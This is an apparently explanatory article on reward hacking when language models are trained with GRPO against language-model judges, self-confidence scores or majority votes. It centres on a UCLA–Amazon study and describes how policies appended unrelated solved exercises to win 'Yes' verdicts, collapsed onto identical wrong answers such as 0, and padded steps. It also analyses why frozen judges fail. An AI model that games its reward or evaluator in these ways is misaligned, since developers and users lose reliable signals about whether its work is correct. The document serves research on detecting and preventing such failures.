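# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning with language-model judges: solution appending, step inflation and step reduction

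## How a language model scores solutions during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes several answers to a question, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number (the reward), and the training algorithm changes the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. In mathematics, a program can score an answer by comparing its final result with a known correct one. Training with this kind of ground-truth reward is often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Many tasks have no answer key, so developers can instead have a second language model read each solution and write an assessment.

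The second model makes mistakes, and training can reward solutions that exploit them. When the reward rises while real performance stays flat or falls, this is usually called reward hacking. A study from UCLA and Amazon, released in December 2025, described three forms of it in mathematical reasoning. In solution appending, the model in training adds an unrelated, correctly solved problem after its attempt at the real one. In step inflation, it splits a solution into more steps than it needs, and in step reduction, it packs the whole solution into one or very few steps. The researchers first called their method SPARK and later renamed it ScalePRM.

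The policy is the language model being trained, and it writes the solutions. The judge is the language model that assesses them. The judge's verdict is its final Yes or No on whether a whole solution is correct.

### One round of training

The ScalePRM researchers trained their policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* divides each round of training, or update, into four steps. The policy generates solutions. The program then computes an advantage for each solution, estimates how far the policy has moved from a reference model, and computes the loss used to change the policy.

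For every problem the policy writes a group of solutions, 16 in the ScalePRM study. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's average reward instead. The advantage of solution i is the distance of its reward from this average, in standard deviations:

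Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

A positive advantage makes the text of a solution more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose one solution of the 16 gets a reward of 1 and the other fifteen get 0. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.242. The rewarded solution then has an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242, or about 3.87, and each of the others has about −0.26. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by 15 instead of 16, arrives at 3.75 and −0.25.)

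*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the general rule for rewards of 0 and 1. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure has an advantage of −√(p/(1−p)). When half the group succeeds, these values are +1 and −1. A lone success in a group of G solutions therefore has an advantage of √(G−1), or 7.94 for the 64 solutions per question in *DeepSeekMath*. When all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group affects the policy only through the pull towards the reference model.

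So GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly, regardless of why the reward was 1. On a problem that the policy cannot yet solve, a single mistaken Yes from the judge produces the same advantage of 3.87 as a correct solution would. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to dividing by the standard deviation for a related reason. Rewards vary little on problems that are much too easy or much too hard, so the division gives those problems extra weight.

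It also follows from the formula that dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between fractional rewards. If fifteen solutions get 0.95 and one gets 1.00, subtracting the mean removes the offset and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so the solution with 1.00 again has an advantage of 3.87. When a group has no larger differences in reward, a difference of 0.05 affects training as much as the difference between right and wrong.

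### From the advantage to single tokens

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so GRPO has to turn one advantage per solution into a push on each token. The objective in *DeepSeekMath*, which training tries to maximise, is

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Aᵢ] − β·KLᵢₜ }

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in solution i. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability of token t under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the solution. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the direction the advantage favours. The ScalePRM study set ε to 0.2. The last term, weighted by β, penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two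 probability distributions differ.

When the reward is for the solution as a whole, every token in it has the same advantage, so a decisive line of algebra gets as much credit as a pointless remark.

The factor 1/|oᵢ| averages over each solution's tokens, so a token's weight depends on the solution's length. With equal advantages, each token of a 200-token solution gets five times the weight of a token in a 1,000-token solution. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the policy therefore comes to favour shorter correct solutions, while longer wrong solutions are penalised less per token. The paper tested this with Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by length and by the standard deviation, and wrong answers became substantially shorter.

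The practical effect of this is less certain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but considers its effect on GRPO minor, because the contributions of right and wrong solutions roughly balance within an update. Wrong answers can still get longer despite that balance, and *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that they are much longer than correct ones when GRPO trains the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The same paper compares GRPO with DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group so that each token counts equally, whichever solution it belongs to.

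Users of verl, the open-source library in which the ScalePRM researchers ran their training, can change both the averaging and the division by the standard deviation, according to its documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*. Any argument about how GRPO treats long or short solutions therefore holds only for particular settings.

### Reward models that return a number and judges that write

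When there is no answer key, the reward has to come from a reward model. Reward models differ in what they output and in how much of a solution each score covers.

A scalar reward model is a network that takes a problem and a solution and returns a number. A judge, also called a generative reward model, writes text instead. A program then extracts the reward from that text, for instance by turning a final "Yes" into 1 and a final "No" into 0. The text can include reasons, which a person can read and which may help the judge reach a better verdict.

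Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, distinguish outcome reward models, which evaluate the entire response, from process reward models, which score it step by step. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, write that an outcome reward arrives only at the last token, whereas a process reward arrives at the end of every reasoning step. Step scores give the algorithm more information about where a solution went wrong, but they require a rule for turning many scores into advantages. *DeepSeekMath* tried a version of GRPO with step scores. This version normalises the scores of all steps in the group together, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for every step that ends at or after that token.

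According to *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), conventional step-scoring models are expensive to set up because they need labels for individual steps, which come from human annotators, model solutions or large numbers of trial continuations. An ordinary language model can judge steps without this training, but it often fails to recognise incorrect reasoning. *Process Reward Models That Think* therefore fine-tunes a judge to write out its check of every step. With 1% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, this judge outperformed both the untrained judges and the conventional scoring models. *GenPRM* similarly uses a judge that reasons in text and runs code before labelling each step.

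### The ScalePRM judges and training runs

The ScalePRM researchers wanted a judge of this kind without using known answers at any point. They built three, which differ in how much each one writes about a solution:

| Judge | What it writes |
|---|---|
| ORM (outcome reward model) | Yes or No |
| PRM (process reward model) | "correct" or "incorrect" for each reasoning step, then Yes or No |
| PRM-CoT (the same with chain of thought) | a written reason and then a label for each reasoning step, then Yes or No |

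All three are language models that produce text, even the ORM, which outputs only one word. To make the training labels, the researchers had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each problem. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every step of each solution several times without seeing the correct answer, and the researchers combined these checks into one consensus label per step.

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the faulty step in a mathematical solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5, PRM-CoT 65.7 and GPT-4o 61.9. In reinforcement learning, however, PRM-CoT produced a better policy than the other PRM. Benchmarks like this use a fixed set of solutions, but during training the policy's solutions change in response to the judge.

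The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 113,000 problems with solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Tags marked every reasoning step and the final answer in these solutions, so that the policy would learn a format the judge could parse. Reinforcement learning then used 17,000 other problems and a KL coefficient β of 0.001. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, each at most 2,048 tokens long. The judge had 14 billion parameters, which stayed fixed while the policy trained. Each batch held 256 problems, or 4,096 solutions to judge, and one pass through the problem set takes about 66 batches.

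The choice of policy may have affected what happened, because GRPO can only reinforce text that the policy samples. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the same base model on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 38.2% when the prompt was the bare question and 23.8% when the prompt contained four worked examples. To explain this, the paper hypothesizes that Qwen's developers had pretrained the model on questions and answers joined as continuous text. If so, the model would have been trained on text in which a new question directly follows an answer, although the later fine-tuning may have weakened its tendency to write this way.

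For comparison, the researchers trained the same policy on a ground-truth reward. PRM-CoT outperformed this reward once format checks were in place, which are rule-based tests of a solution's layout that set the reward to zero on failure. In a control run where a coin flip decided the reward, accuracy stayed at its starting level.

They tried four ways of turning the judge's text into a training signal:

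- Process-Aware Rewards use the verdict alone.
- Step-Augmented Process Rewards mix the verdict with the share of steps that the judge labels correct.
- Selective Advantage starts from the verdict and withholds credit from steps whose labels disagree with it.
- Global Step-Reward, which the researchers took over from earlier work, divides step scores by the number of steps in the solution.

### What counts as reward hacking

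*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It compares two reward functions, the true one and the proxy used in training. The pair is hackable if one policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic scores 1, and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0. Under the true reward, they score 1 and 2.

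Skalse and colleagues also prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant and so distinguishes nothing. Practically every useful judge is therefore hackable, and the definition cannot be used to separate good judges from bad ones. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative. For any given judge, it remains an open question whether training reaches the policies on which the judge's reward differs from the true reward.

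ScalePRM tracked both the training reward and accuracy on competition problems with known answers, which played no part in the reward. A rising reward with falling accuracy is reward hacking under the formal definition. The working definition also includes the milder case where the reward rises and accuracy stays flat, because the policy has still learned to score better without solving more problems.

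A frozen judge is vulnerable to this because the policy keeps changing. Pan and colleagues point out that as training goes on, the policy's text becomes less and less like the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *DeepSeekMath* addressed the same problem by retraining its reward model on new solutions from the policy, with 10% of older data mixed in.

The KL penalty is the more common safeguard. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* explains that the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which a learned reward model is accurate, and that training with rule-based answer checks can omit it. The ScalePRM runs used a learned judge, which was a reason to keep the penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, a fortieth of its weight in *DeepSeekMath*.

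A theorem of Mroueh's allows a rough estimate of how much such a penalty can limit changes in the policy. It assumes rewards of 0 and 1, no clipping, and a policy that reaches the optimum in every round. Apart from a small smoothing constant, the odds of a rewarded answer (any answer with a reward of 1, including a wrong one that the judge has accepted) after a round are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(1/(β√(p(1−p)))), where p is the success rate of the previous round. The square root is at most one half, so the factor is at least e²⁰⁰⁰ for β = 0.001 and at least e⁵⁰ for the 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. These figures come from the formula, and a real run makes small updates and stops far short of the optimum. Still, on this estimate neither penalty would prevent a rewarded kind of answer from becoming dominant in the long run.

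## Solution appending: adding an easy solved problem after a wrong answer

The simplest reward in the ScalePRM study is the judge's verdict, with 1 for Yes and 0 for No. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *SPARK*, the ScalePRM paper under its original title, write it as

r(s) = 1[valid format] · y

Here s is the solution and y is the verdict. The bracketed term is 1 if the solution passes the format check and 0 if it fails. The researchers also trained the policy without the bracketed term, so that r(s) = y. In those runs the policy learned solution appending, and the judge's reward rose to its maximum.

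### Training without a format check

Rahman and colleagues tried this reward with each of their three judges. With the PRM and PRM-CoT, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates (0.75 to 1.5 passes through the training problems). With the ORM, which writes only Yes or No, training went smoothly until about update 400 (roughly six passes), then suddenly collapsed.

The researchers measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder contest for high-school students. They averaged over eight solutions per problem. Accuracy fell to near zero on all three sets. The drop on MATH-500 is more informative because, before reinforcement learning, the policy solved about 78% of its problems and no more than 10% of either AIME set.

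When the researchers kept the format check, the policy reached 85.4% on MATH-500 with the same verdict reward from PRM-CoT. This is good evidence that the missing format check caused the failure, but it does less to explain how the judge came to accept the bad solutions.

### The walking-speed example

Rahman and colleagues print one response from a policy trained this way. In the problem, Aya walks 9 kilometres every morning and stops at a coffee shop for t minutes. Including the stop, the outing takes 4 hours at s kilometres per hour and 2 hours and 24 minutes at s + 2 kilometres per hour. The question is how many minutes it takes at s + ½ kilometres per hour. This is the first problem of the 2024 AIME I, and the answer is 204, according to *2024 AIME I Problem 1*, a solution page from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh.

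The policy writes an equation for each speed and subtracts one from the other:

9/s − 9/(s+2) = 1.6

The positive solution is s = 2.5, and the policy gives this walking speed as its final answer, but the question asked for a time. At 2.5 kilometres per hour the walk takes 3.6 hours, so the stop lasts 24 minutes. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 3 hours, so the correct answer, including the stop, is 204 minutes.

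The response continues with a new exercise, multiplying −½ by the matrix (−1 10). The policy explains the rule, multiplies both entries and gets (½ −5), which is correct. It then repeats the whole exercise. The judge gave this response a reward of 1.0.

The example does not clearly show that the added matrix exercise caused the judge to write Yes. Rahman and colleagues left out some steps from the middle of the attempt, but all the equations they print are sound, and 2.5 is a correct intermediate result. A judge that checks one step at a time might find no errors, and might have written Yes without the exercise. The researchers do not name the judge or report the verdict on the same response cut off after 2.5. A first attempt containing a clear error would have made a better demonstration.

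### How an appended exercise can earn a Yes

The judge receives the problem and the policy's whole response. Without a format check, the reward does not depend on where the response ends, so the judge assesses an added second problem as part of the "solution".

The ORM is then prompted with "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" In the walking example, the last answer before that question would be the matrix (½ −5), which is correct. The PRM and PRM-CoT are prompted with "Let's verify step by step", and they label the steps before giving a verdict. A correctly solved exercise adds steps that deserve the label "correct". Rahman and colleagues argue that the verdict implicitly depends on the step labels, because a language model's next words depend on what it has already written. If so, a run of "correct" labels at the end could make a Yes verdict more likely.

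Neither prompt specifies that "the answer" must be the answer to the problem posed. A human marker would assume this, but the judges had to learn it from training data that gave them little opportunity to do so. The data held about 63,000 examples after filtering, drawn from 8,000 problems. Each example paired one problem with one attempt at it, and the instructions for writing the solutions asked for the answer on the last line. On this data, a judge that checks the last answer does as well as one that checks the answer to the problem posed. Their verdicts differ only when a response contains a second problem.

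Qwen3-32B, which produced the training labels, had similar instructions. It had to check the reasoning, calculations and logic of each step, and its prompt included two worked examples of grading, one for a sound solution and one for a solution with a calculation error. Neither example showed a solution that answered a different question from the one asked.

The prompts and the make-up of the data are documented, but their role in the failure is inferred. Rahman and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the judge ends up evaluating the appended problem instead of the real one. This explanation fits the rewards, but they print no assessment from the judge to support it. PRM-CoT generates a reason for every label, so its output on the walking problem could have shown which problem it was checking.

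Some independent evidence suggests that reward models make little use of the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed or altered parts of the input to several reward models for mathematics and measured how much the scores changed. Deleting the whole question changed the scores relatively little, often less than deleting the second half of the solution did. This suggests that the end of a solution strongly affects its score.

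They also used a reward model to pick the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 64.4% without selection to 66.5% when the reward model was given the question and 66.1% when it was not, so most of the gain did not depend on the question.

This only partly supports the account above. Xu and colleagues tested models that return a number, not judges that write text. The scores changed more when solutions were paired with the wrong questions than when the question was deleted, so the mismatch did affect the scores. An appended exercise may be harder to detect because the response begins with an attempt at the right problem.

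### How the habit spreads through a group

For GRPO to reinforce the habit, some early response must have contained a second problem by chance. The base model's suspected pretraining on joined questions and answers may have made this fairly likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, repeats itself at the end of up to about 20% of its responses on MATH-500, compared with about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The matrix exercise in the walking example is also a question followed by its answer, and it also repeats. However, the suspected pretraining and the repetition rate both concern the model before the ScalePRM researchers fine-tuned it on tidy solutions, and the researchers did not trace where the first appended problems came from.

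The behavior can be rare at the start. Each update covers 4,096 responses, so if one response in a thousand contained an appended exercise that the judge accepted, every update would include about four.

The advantage of a response with an accepted exercise depends on the rest of the group. On a problem that the policy cannot solve, a lone response of this kind has an advantage of 3.87. On an easy problem with 12 correct solutions, it would be one of 13 responses to get a Yes, and its advantage would be only 0.48. The hard problem therefore reinforces appending about eight times more strongly per response than the easy one does.

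*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a further property of these advantages. If a share p of the group gets a reward of 1, the share multiplied by the advantage of each rewarded response equals √(p(1−p)). For a group of 16 on a problem with no correct solutions, this gives the following values, worked out from the formula:

| Responses with an accepted exercise | Advantage of each | Advantage of each honest failure | Total positive advantage |
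|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 6.93 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none left | 0 |

The total push towards appending doubles as appending spreads from one response to half the group. After that the push weakens, but the penalty on each remaining wrong answer without an appended exercise keeps growing. Once all 16 responses append an exercise, the judge's reward settles at 1.0 and has no further effect on training. Only the weak KL penalty then pulls the policy back towards its old behaviour, so the policy is unlikely to stop appending.

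GRPO averages over the tokens in each response, which works slightly against solution appending. An appended exercise that doubles the length of a response halves the weight of each token. This makes little difference on a hard problem, because no shorter response in the group has a positive advantage.

The matrix exercise can follow any answer, whereas a correct solution to the walking problem is of little use on a geometry problem. Updates on quite different problems can therefore reinforce the same text, which gives appending another advantage over real problem-solving that the formula does not capture. This is also an inference, since Rahman and colleagues do not report how often the policy reused an exercise or what share of its responses contained one.

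### Why accuracy fell on problems the policy could solve

This does not yet explain why the policy would stop solving MATH-500 problems. It could already solve most of them, and a correct solution also gets a reward of 1.

Mroueh's theory, which explicitly covers rewards from a language-model judge, makes the puzzle harder to solve. Its formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of every rewarded response to a given problem by the same factor, so two kinds of rewarded response stay in the same ratio as in the reference model.

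Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and writes an accepted appended exercise once in 1,000. After training, ten out of eleven accepted responses would be appended exercises. If the model instead solved the problem 78 times in 100, with the same rate of accepted appended exercises, only about one accepted response in 780 would be. The actual results did not match the theory's prediction that appending takes over on hard problems and stays rare on easy ones.

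One likely reason is that the theory treats each problem separately, while a real policy uses the same network for all of them. The text just after a final answer is similar across problems, so a habit learned on hard problems can easily carry over to easy ones.

GRPO's credit assignment may also have done damage, because when the judge accepts an appended exercise, GRPO also rewards the failed attempt before it. In the walking example, training would have reinforced stopping at 2.5 along with the matrix exercise. Once an exercise reliably produces a Yes, the reward no longer depends on the quality of the attempt before it.

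Part of the drop could also come from how the researchers scored the tests. If the scoring program takes the last boxed expression in a response as the final answer, and the appended exercise ends in one, the program marks a correct solution as wrong. Rahman and colleagues do not describe how their program handled responses with two answers. Scoring only the text up to the first final answer would show how much ability the policy had actually lost.

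The reward was still badly wrong in either case. The same policy, trained on a ground-truth reward, solved 83.7% of MATH-500 and 26.7% of AIME 2024, so the policies with a training reward of 1.0 could not plausibly have been solving every training problem.

### What sways the judge, and why the ORM failed later

Rahman and colleagues do not isolate what about the appended text changes the verdict. It could be the position of the last answer, the number of correct steps or the repetition, or the judge could be unreliable on text so unlike its training data. To help separate these explanations, one could compare the verdicts when the exercise comes before the real attempt, has a wrong answer, or is replaced with ordinary prose of the same length. Running the same tests on first attempts of varying quality would show whether an appended exercise can make the judge accept any failed attempt,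 or only near misses such as 2.5.

They do not explain the delay with the ORM either. Perhaps this judge accepted appended exercises less often, so the policy took longer to find a version that worked. This judge writes no step labels, so extra correct steps have one less way to influence its verdict. The delay could also be luck, since the first accepted exercise occurs by chance and they mention no repeated runs.

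A third possibility is that the ORM run failed in some other way. The researchers describe appending as the general mechanism in the runs without format checks, but they report a reward of 1.0 only for the PRM and PRM-CoT. For the ORM, they report a "sudden collapse" after smooth progress. The evidence for solution appending is therefore weaker for this run than for the other two.

Because of this delay, a researcher who stopped at update 300, after the ORM had assessed about 1.2 million responses, could have concluded that the ORM was safe to train against. Other measures of judge quality did not reliably show whether a judge was safe either. PRM-CoT was among the first to fail without format checks, even though with them it produced the best policy of the three judges, averaging 41.1% on MATH-500 and the two AIME sets, against 33.5% for the ORM.

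### Conditions for the exploit

Solution appending works only if the policy can keep writing after its answer. The limit of 2,048 tokens left plenty of room to add a short exercise after most attempts. The study's format check prevents this with three layout rules, one of which forbids any text after the answer.

The reward must also work without a known answer. A program that compares the final answer with 204 would give the walking response 0, whether it took 2.5 or (½ −5) as the final answer.

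The remaining condition is a frozen judge, which keeps accepting the same trick however often the policy uses it. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that a policy appended solved problems to raise a confidence score from a frozen model, but did not when that model was updated along with the policy. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether updating the judge would also prevent appending when the reward is a verdict.

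## Appending against a reward for the model's own confidence

A policy can learn solution appending even when no judge writes a verdict. Zhao and colleagues reported this in May 2025, seven months before the ScalePRM study, while testing INTUITOR. The method keeps GRPO but replaces the reward with self-certainty, a measure of how confident a language model is in a piece of text. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scorer here, rather than a judge, because it writes no assessment.

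### How self-certainty works

Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, and averages the result over the response:

Self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/(|o|·|V|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(|V|·pᵢ(j))

Here q is the problem, o is the response and |o| is its length in tokens. V is the vocabulary, U is the uniform distribution over V, and pᵢ(j) is the scorer's probability for token j at position i.

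Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. If each has a probability of 0.25, the score at that position is 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is 0.43. If one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the score is 2.08.

The formula does not use the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues chose the measure because models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, so confidence often correlates with correctness. In their main experiment, they trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems for 58 updates. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a ground-truth reward.

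### Why an easy exercise raises the score

Because self-certainty is an average, adding text raises it whenever the new text scores above the existing average. If an attempt has n tokens with an average score of c₁, and the added text has m tokens with an average of c₂, the new score is

(n·c₁ + m·c₂) / (n + m)

In an invented example, a failed attempt of 400 tokens averages 0.43 and an easy exercise of 200 tokens averages 2.08. Appending the exercise raises the score of the whole response to 0.98, and a second copy raises it to 1.25. Each further copy brings the score closer to 2.08, because the failed attempt makes up a smaller share of the response.

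Zhao and colleagues tested two other rewards, and the results show how much the averaging matters. The first reward was the total log-probability of a response, which can only fall as tokens are added. Responses became much shorter, and accuracy dropped sharply. The second was this total divided by the number of tokens, and responses became too long. The two runs used models of different sizes, so the comparison is not exact, but both changes in length are what one would expect from the formulas.

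Unlike a verdict, self-certainty can also favor one correct solution over another. Suppose all seven responses in a group solve the problem, six score 0.43, and the seventh scores 0.98 because of an added exercise. If the verdict were Yes for all seven, every advantage would be zero. Under self-certainty, the response with the exercise has an advantage of 2.45 and each of the others has −0.41. Training would therefore reinforce appending even on problems that the policy can already solve. The pressure continues after every response contains an exercise, because a longer or more predictable exercise can still score higher.

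### A frozen scorer and an updated one

Zhao and colleagues compared scoring by a frozen copy of the base model with scoring by the policy itself, which changed with every update. Both runs used 224 responses per update.

With the frozen scorer, the policy began adding an already solved problem to its answers around update 100. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. With seven responses per problem, as in the researchers' main experiments, the policy had seen less than half of the training problems by then. With the updated scorer, length did not jump and accuracy did not collapse. The researchers concluded that updating the scorer prevents this kind of exploitation.

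The paper prints no response from the frozen run, mentions no repeated runs, and does not explain in detail why updating helped. The averaging formula suggests one reason. A frozen scorer is always more confident about the easy exercise than about the real attempt, so appending always raises the reward. An updated scorer becomes more confident in whatever training reinforces. If training mostly reinforces ordinary solutions, the gap between c₁ and c₂ may shrink before appending spreads.

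The same process could instead increase appending if it is common from the start, because the scorer would then become more confident in the appended text too. This may have happened with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Under the original INTUITOR recipe, which uses the updated scorer, this model solved the given problem and went straight on to an unrelated one. It did so even before the first update, and more often as training continued.

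Zhao and colleagues fixed this by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more responses per problem. They made these changes together, so it is unclear which mattered. The 7B model then reached 75.0% on MATH-500, the same as with a ground-truth reward. Zhao and colleagues do not show that self-certainty caused the growth in unrelated problems, but the case weakens the claim that an updated scorer prevents appending. It also shows that a base model can append unrelated problems before any reward reinforces this behavior.

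They report a related problem in which a policy trained on incomplete questions may become more confident in writing its own problem-like text than in answering. In their experience, this usually reduced accuracy only slightly, and models recovered once they trained on cleaner data.

### Longer runs that ended in collapse

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran INTUITOR in *ScalePRM* and got a much worse result. The training reward rose steadily, but accuracy collapsed after about 150 updates. They measured accuracy as pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct, so after the collapse the policy rarely found the right answer even with 16 attempts. According to their brief description, the policy had learned to give confidently wrong answers.

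They do not state whether their scorer was frozen or updated. The collapse is consistent with the earlier comparison if the scorer was frozen, but contradicts the claim that updating is enough if it was updated. They also do not mention appended problems, so this run may have failed in a different way.

The length of training could explain part of the difference. If the run used the study's usual batches of 4,096 responses, the policy had produced about 614,000 responses by update 150. The 7B run by Zhao and colleagues lasted 117 updates and produced at most about 120,000. It may have ended before a collapse.

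Later work provides clearer evidence on scorers that change during training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested self-certainty on several Qwen and Llama models, using problems from mathematics, science and graph puzzles. The study shares its first author with ScalePRM. Self-certainty is calculated from the current policy's probabilities, so the scorer changed as the policy trained. Performance still collapsed in every setting, after about 200 updates for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics.

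| | Zhao and colleagues | ScalePRM | Rahman, Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 7,500 | 17,000 (usual setting) | 1,024 |
| Responses per update | 224 | 4,096 (usual setting) | 512 |
| Scorer | frozen and updated | not stated | updated |
| Result | frozen: appending and collapse near update 100; updated: stable | collapse after about 150 updates | collapse in all settings |

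He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) obtained a milder result in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 problems and tuned the settings for each of five label-free rewards. Self-certainty was among the slowest to degrade and did not collapse within one pass through the problems, whereas Rahman, Shen and colleagues' 200 updates amount to more than 12 passes through a much smaller set. The two results are therefore compatible, especially since nearly all of He and colleagues' settings degraded eventually.

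So updating the scorer is not enough to prevent reward hacking. It removes the fixed target that the policy exploited in the frozen run, but it adds no information about which answers are right. The method TANGO does add that information, by retraining its judge on known answers. It is less clear whether an updated scorer at least prevents appending, because the reports of these later collapses do not describe the policies' outputs in enough detail.

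### Majority vote and identical wrong answers

A majority vote is another reward that changes with the policy. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, and a program treats the most common final answer as the correct one. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

ScalePRM tested this with 16 solutions per problem. At first, accuracy kept pace with that from training on a ground-truth reward. After about 150 updates it collapsed, because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer in every solution.

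This can start when, for example, six of the 16 solutions in a group share a wrong answer, four have the correct answer and the other six each have a different wrong answer. The six that agree each get an advantage of 1.29. The other ten, including the four correct solutions, each get −0.77, so training makes the correct answer less likely. Once all 16 solutions give the same wrong answer, the reward can no longer correct the mistake.

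He and colleagues derive where this process leads. If the current share of the majority answer is p, and the policy could fully optimise the reward with a KL penalty of weight β, the new share would be

p* = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). A real update moves the policy only part of the way, but repeated updates bring that answer's share towards 1 if it remains the majority answer and its share keeps growing. The policy then ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start.

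This explains the early gains. If the correct answer appears in 40% of solutions and no other answer is as common, training can raise its share to 100%. He et al. saw the same tendency when they trained on 25 problems one at a time with a related confidence reward. On 22 of them, the policy only became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

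The theory does not fully explain the later collapse. If each problem kept its initial majority answer, accuracy should level off near the share of problems on which that answer was correct. For accuracy to fall far below this level, the majority answers must change during training.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues report an extreme example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science problems. In a problem about preparing a sucrose solution, the policy correctly calculates that 68.4 grams are needed. In another, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derives the correct expression, τ₀/k. In both cases it then gives 0 as its final answer. All the solutions to each problem have this same final answer, so the reward is 1.0.

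The policy could still do the reasoning in these two cases, but the reward no longer depended on it. The policy can answer 0 to any problem, just as it could append the matrix exercise to any solution in the judge-based runs. If the program took the last answer in each response, the policy could also produce the same answer every time by ending every solution with the same exercise. None of these studies reports this under a majority vote, and writing 0 is simpler.

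According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), this kind of collapse occurs because an update that makes an answer more likely on one problem can also make it more likely on others. These shared changes accumulate until one answer dominates on every problem. In one experiment, removing the shared change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. In a neural network, however, the instability moved to another pattern shared across problems, and accuracy still suffered. Balancing how often each answer occurs is therefore not a reliable remedy.

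Some models do better than others when a majority vote supplies the reward. In the tests by Rahman, Shen and colleagues, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen models improved with it, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B remained stable on mathematics. Specialisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the policy in the ScalePRM study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was also specialised in mathematics. One difference between the studies is that Rahman, Shen and colleagues kept only problems that the starting model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This removed problems with no correct solution to reinforce, and the ScalePRM researchers do not mention such a filter. The ScalePRM run also used eight times as many responses per update, so Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may have remained stable partly because it had less training.

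Majority votes also produced the consensus labels for the ScalePRM judges, and the method worked well there. Those votes covered a fixed set of solutions and ended before reinforcement learning began, so the policy could not influence them.

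## Step inflation when the reward includes the share of correct steps

A verdict gives the same score to a solution that fails on its last line and to one that is wrong from the start. A reward that also counts correct steps can give partial credit. Rahman and colleagues tested one, the Step-Augmented Process Reward:

r(s) = 1[valid format] · (0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y)

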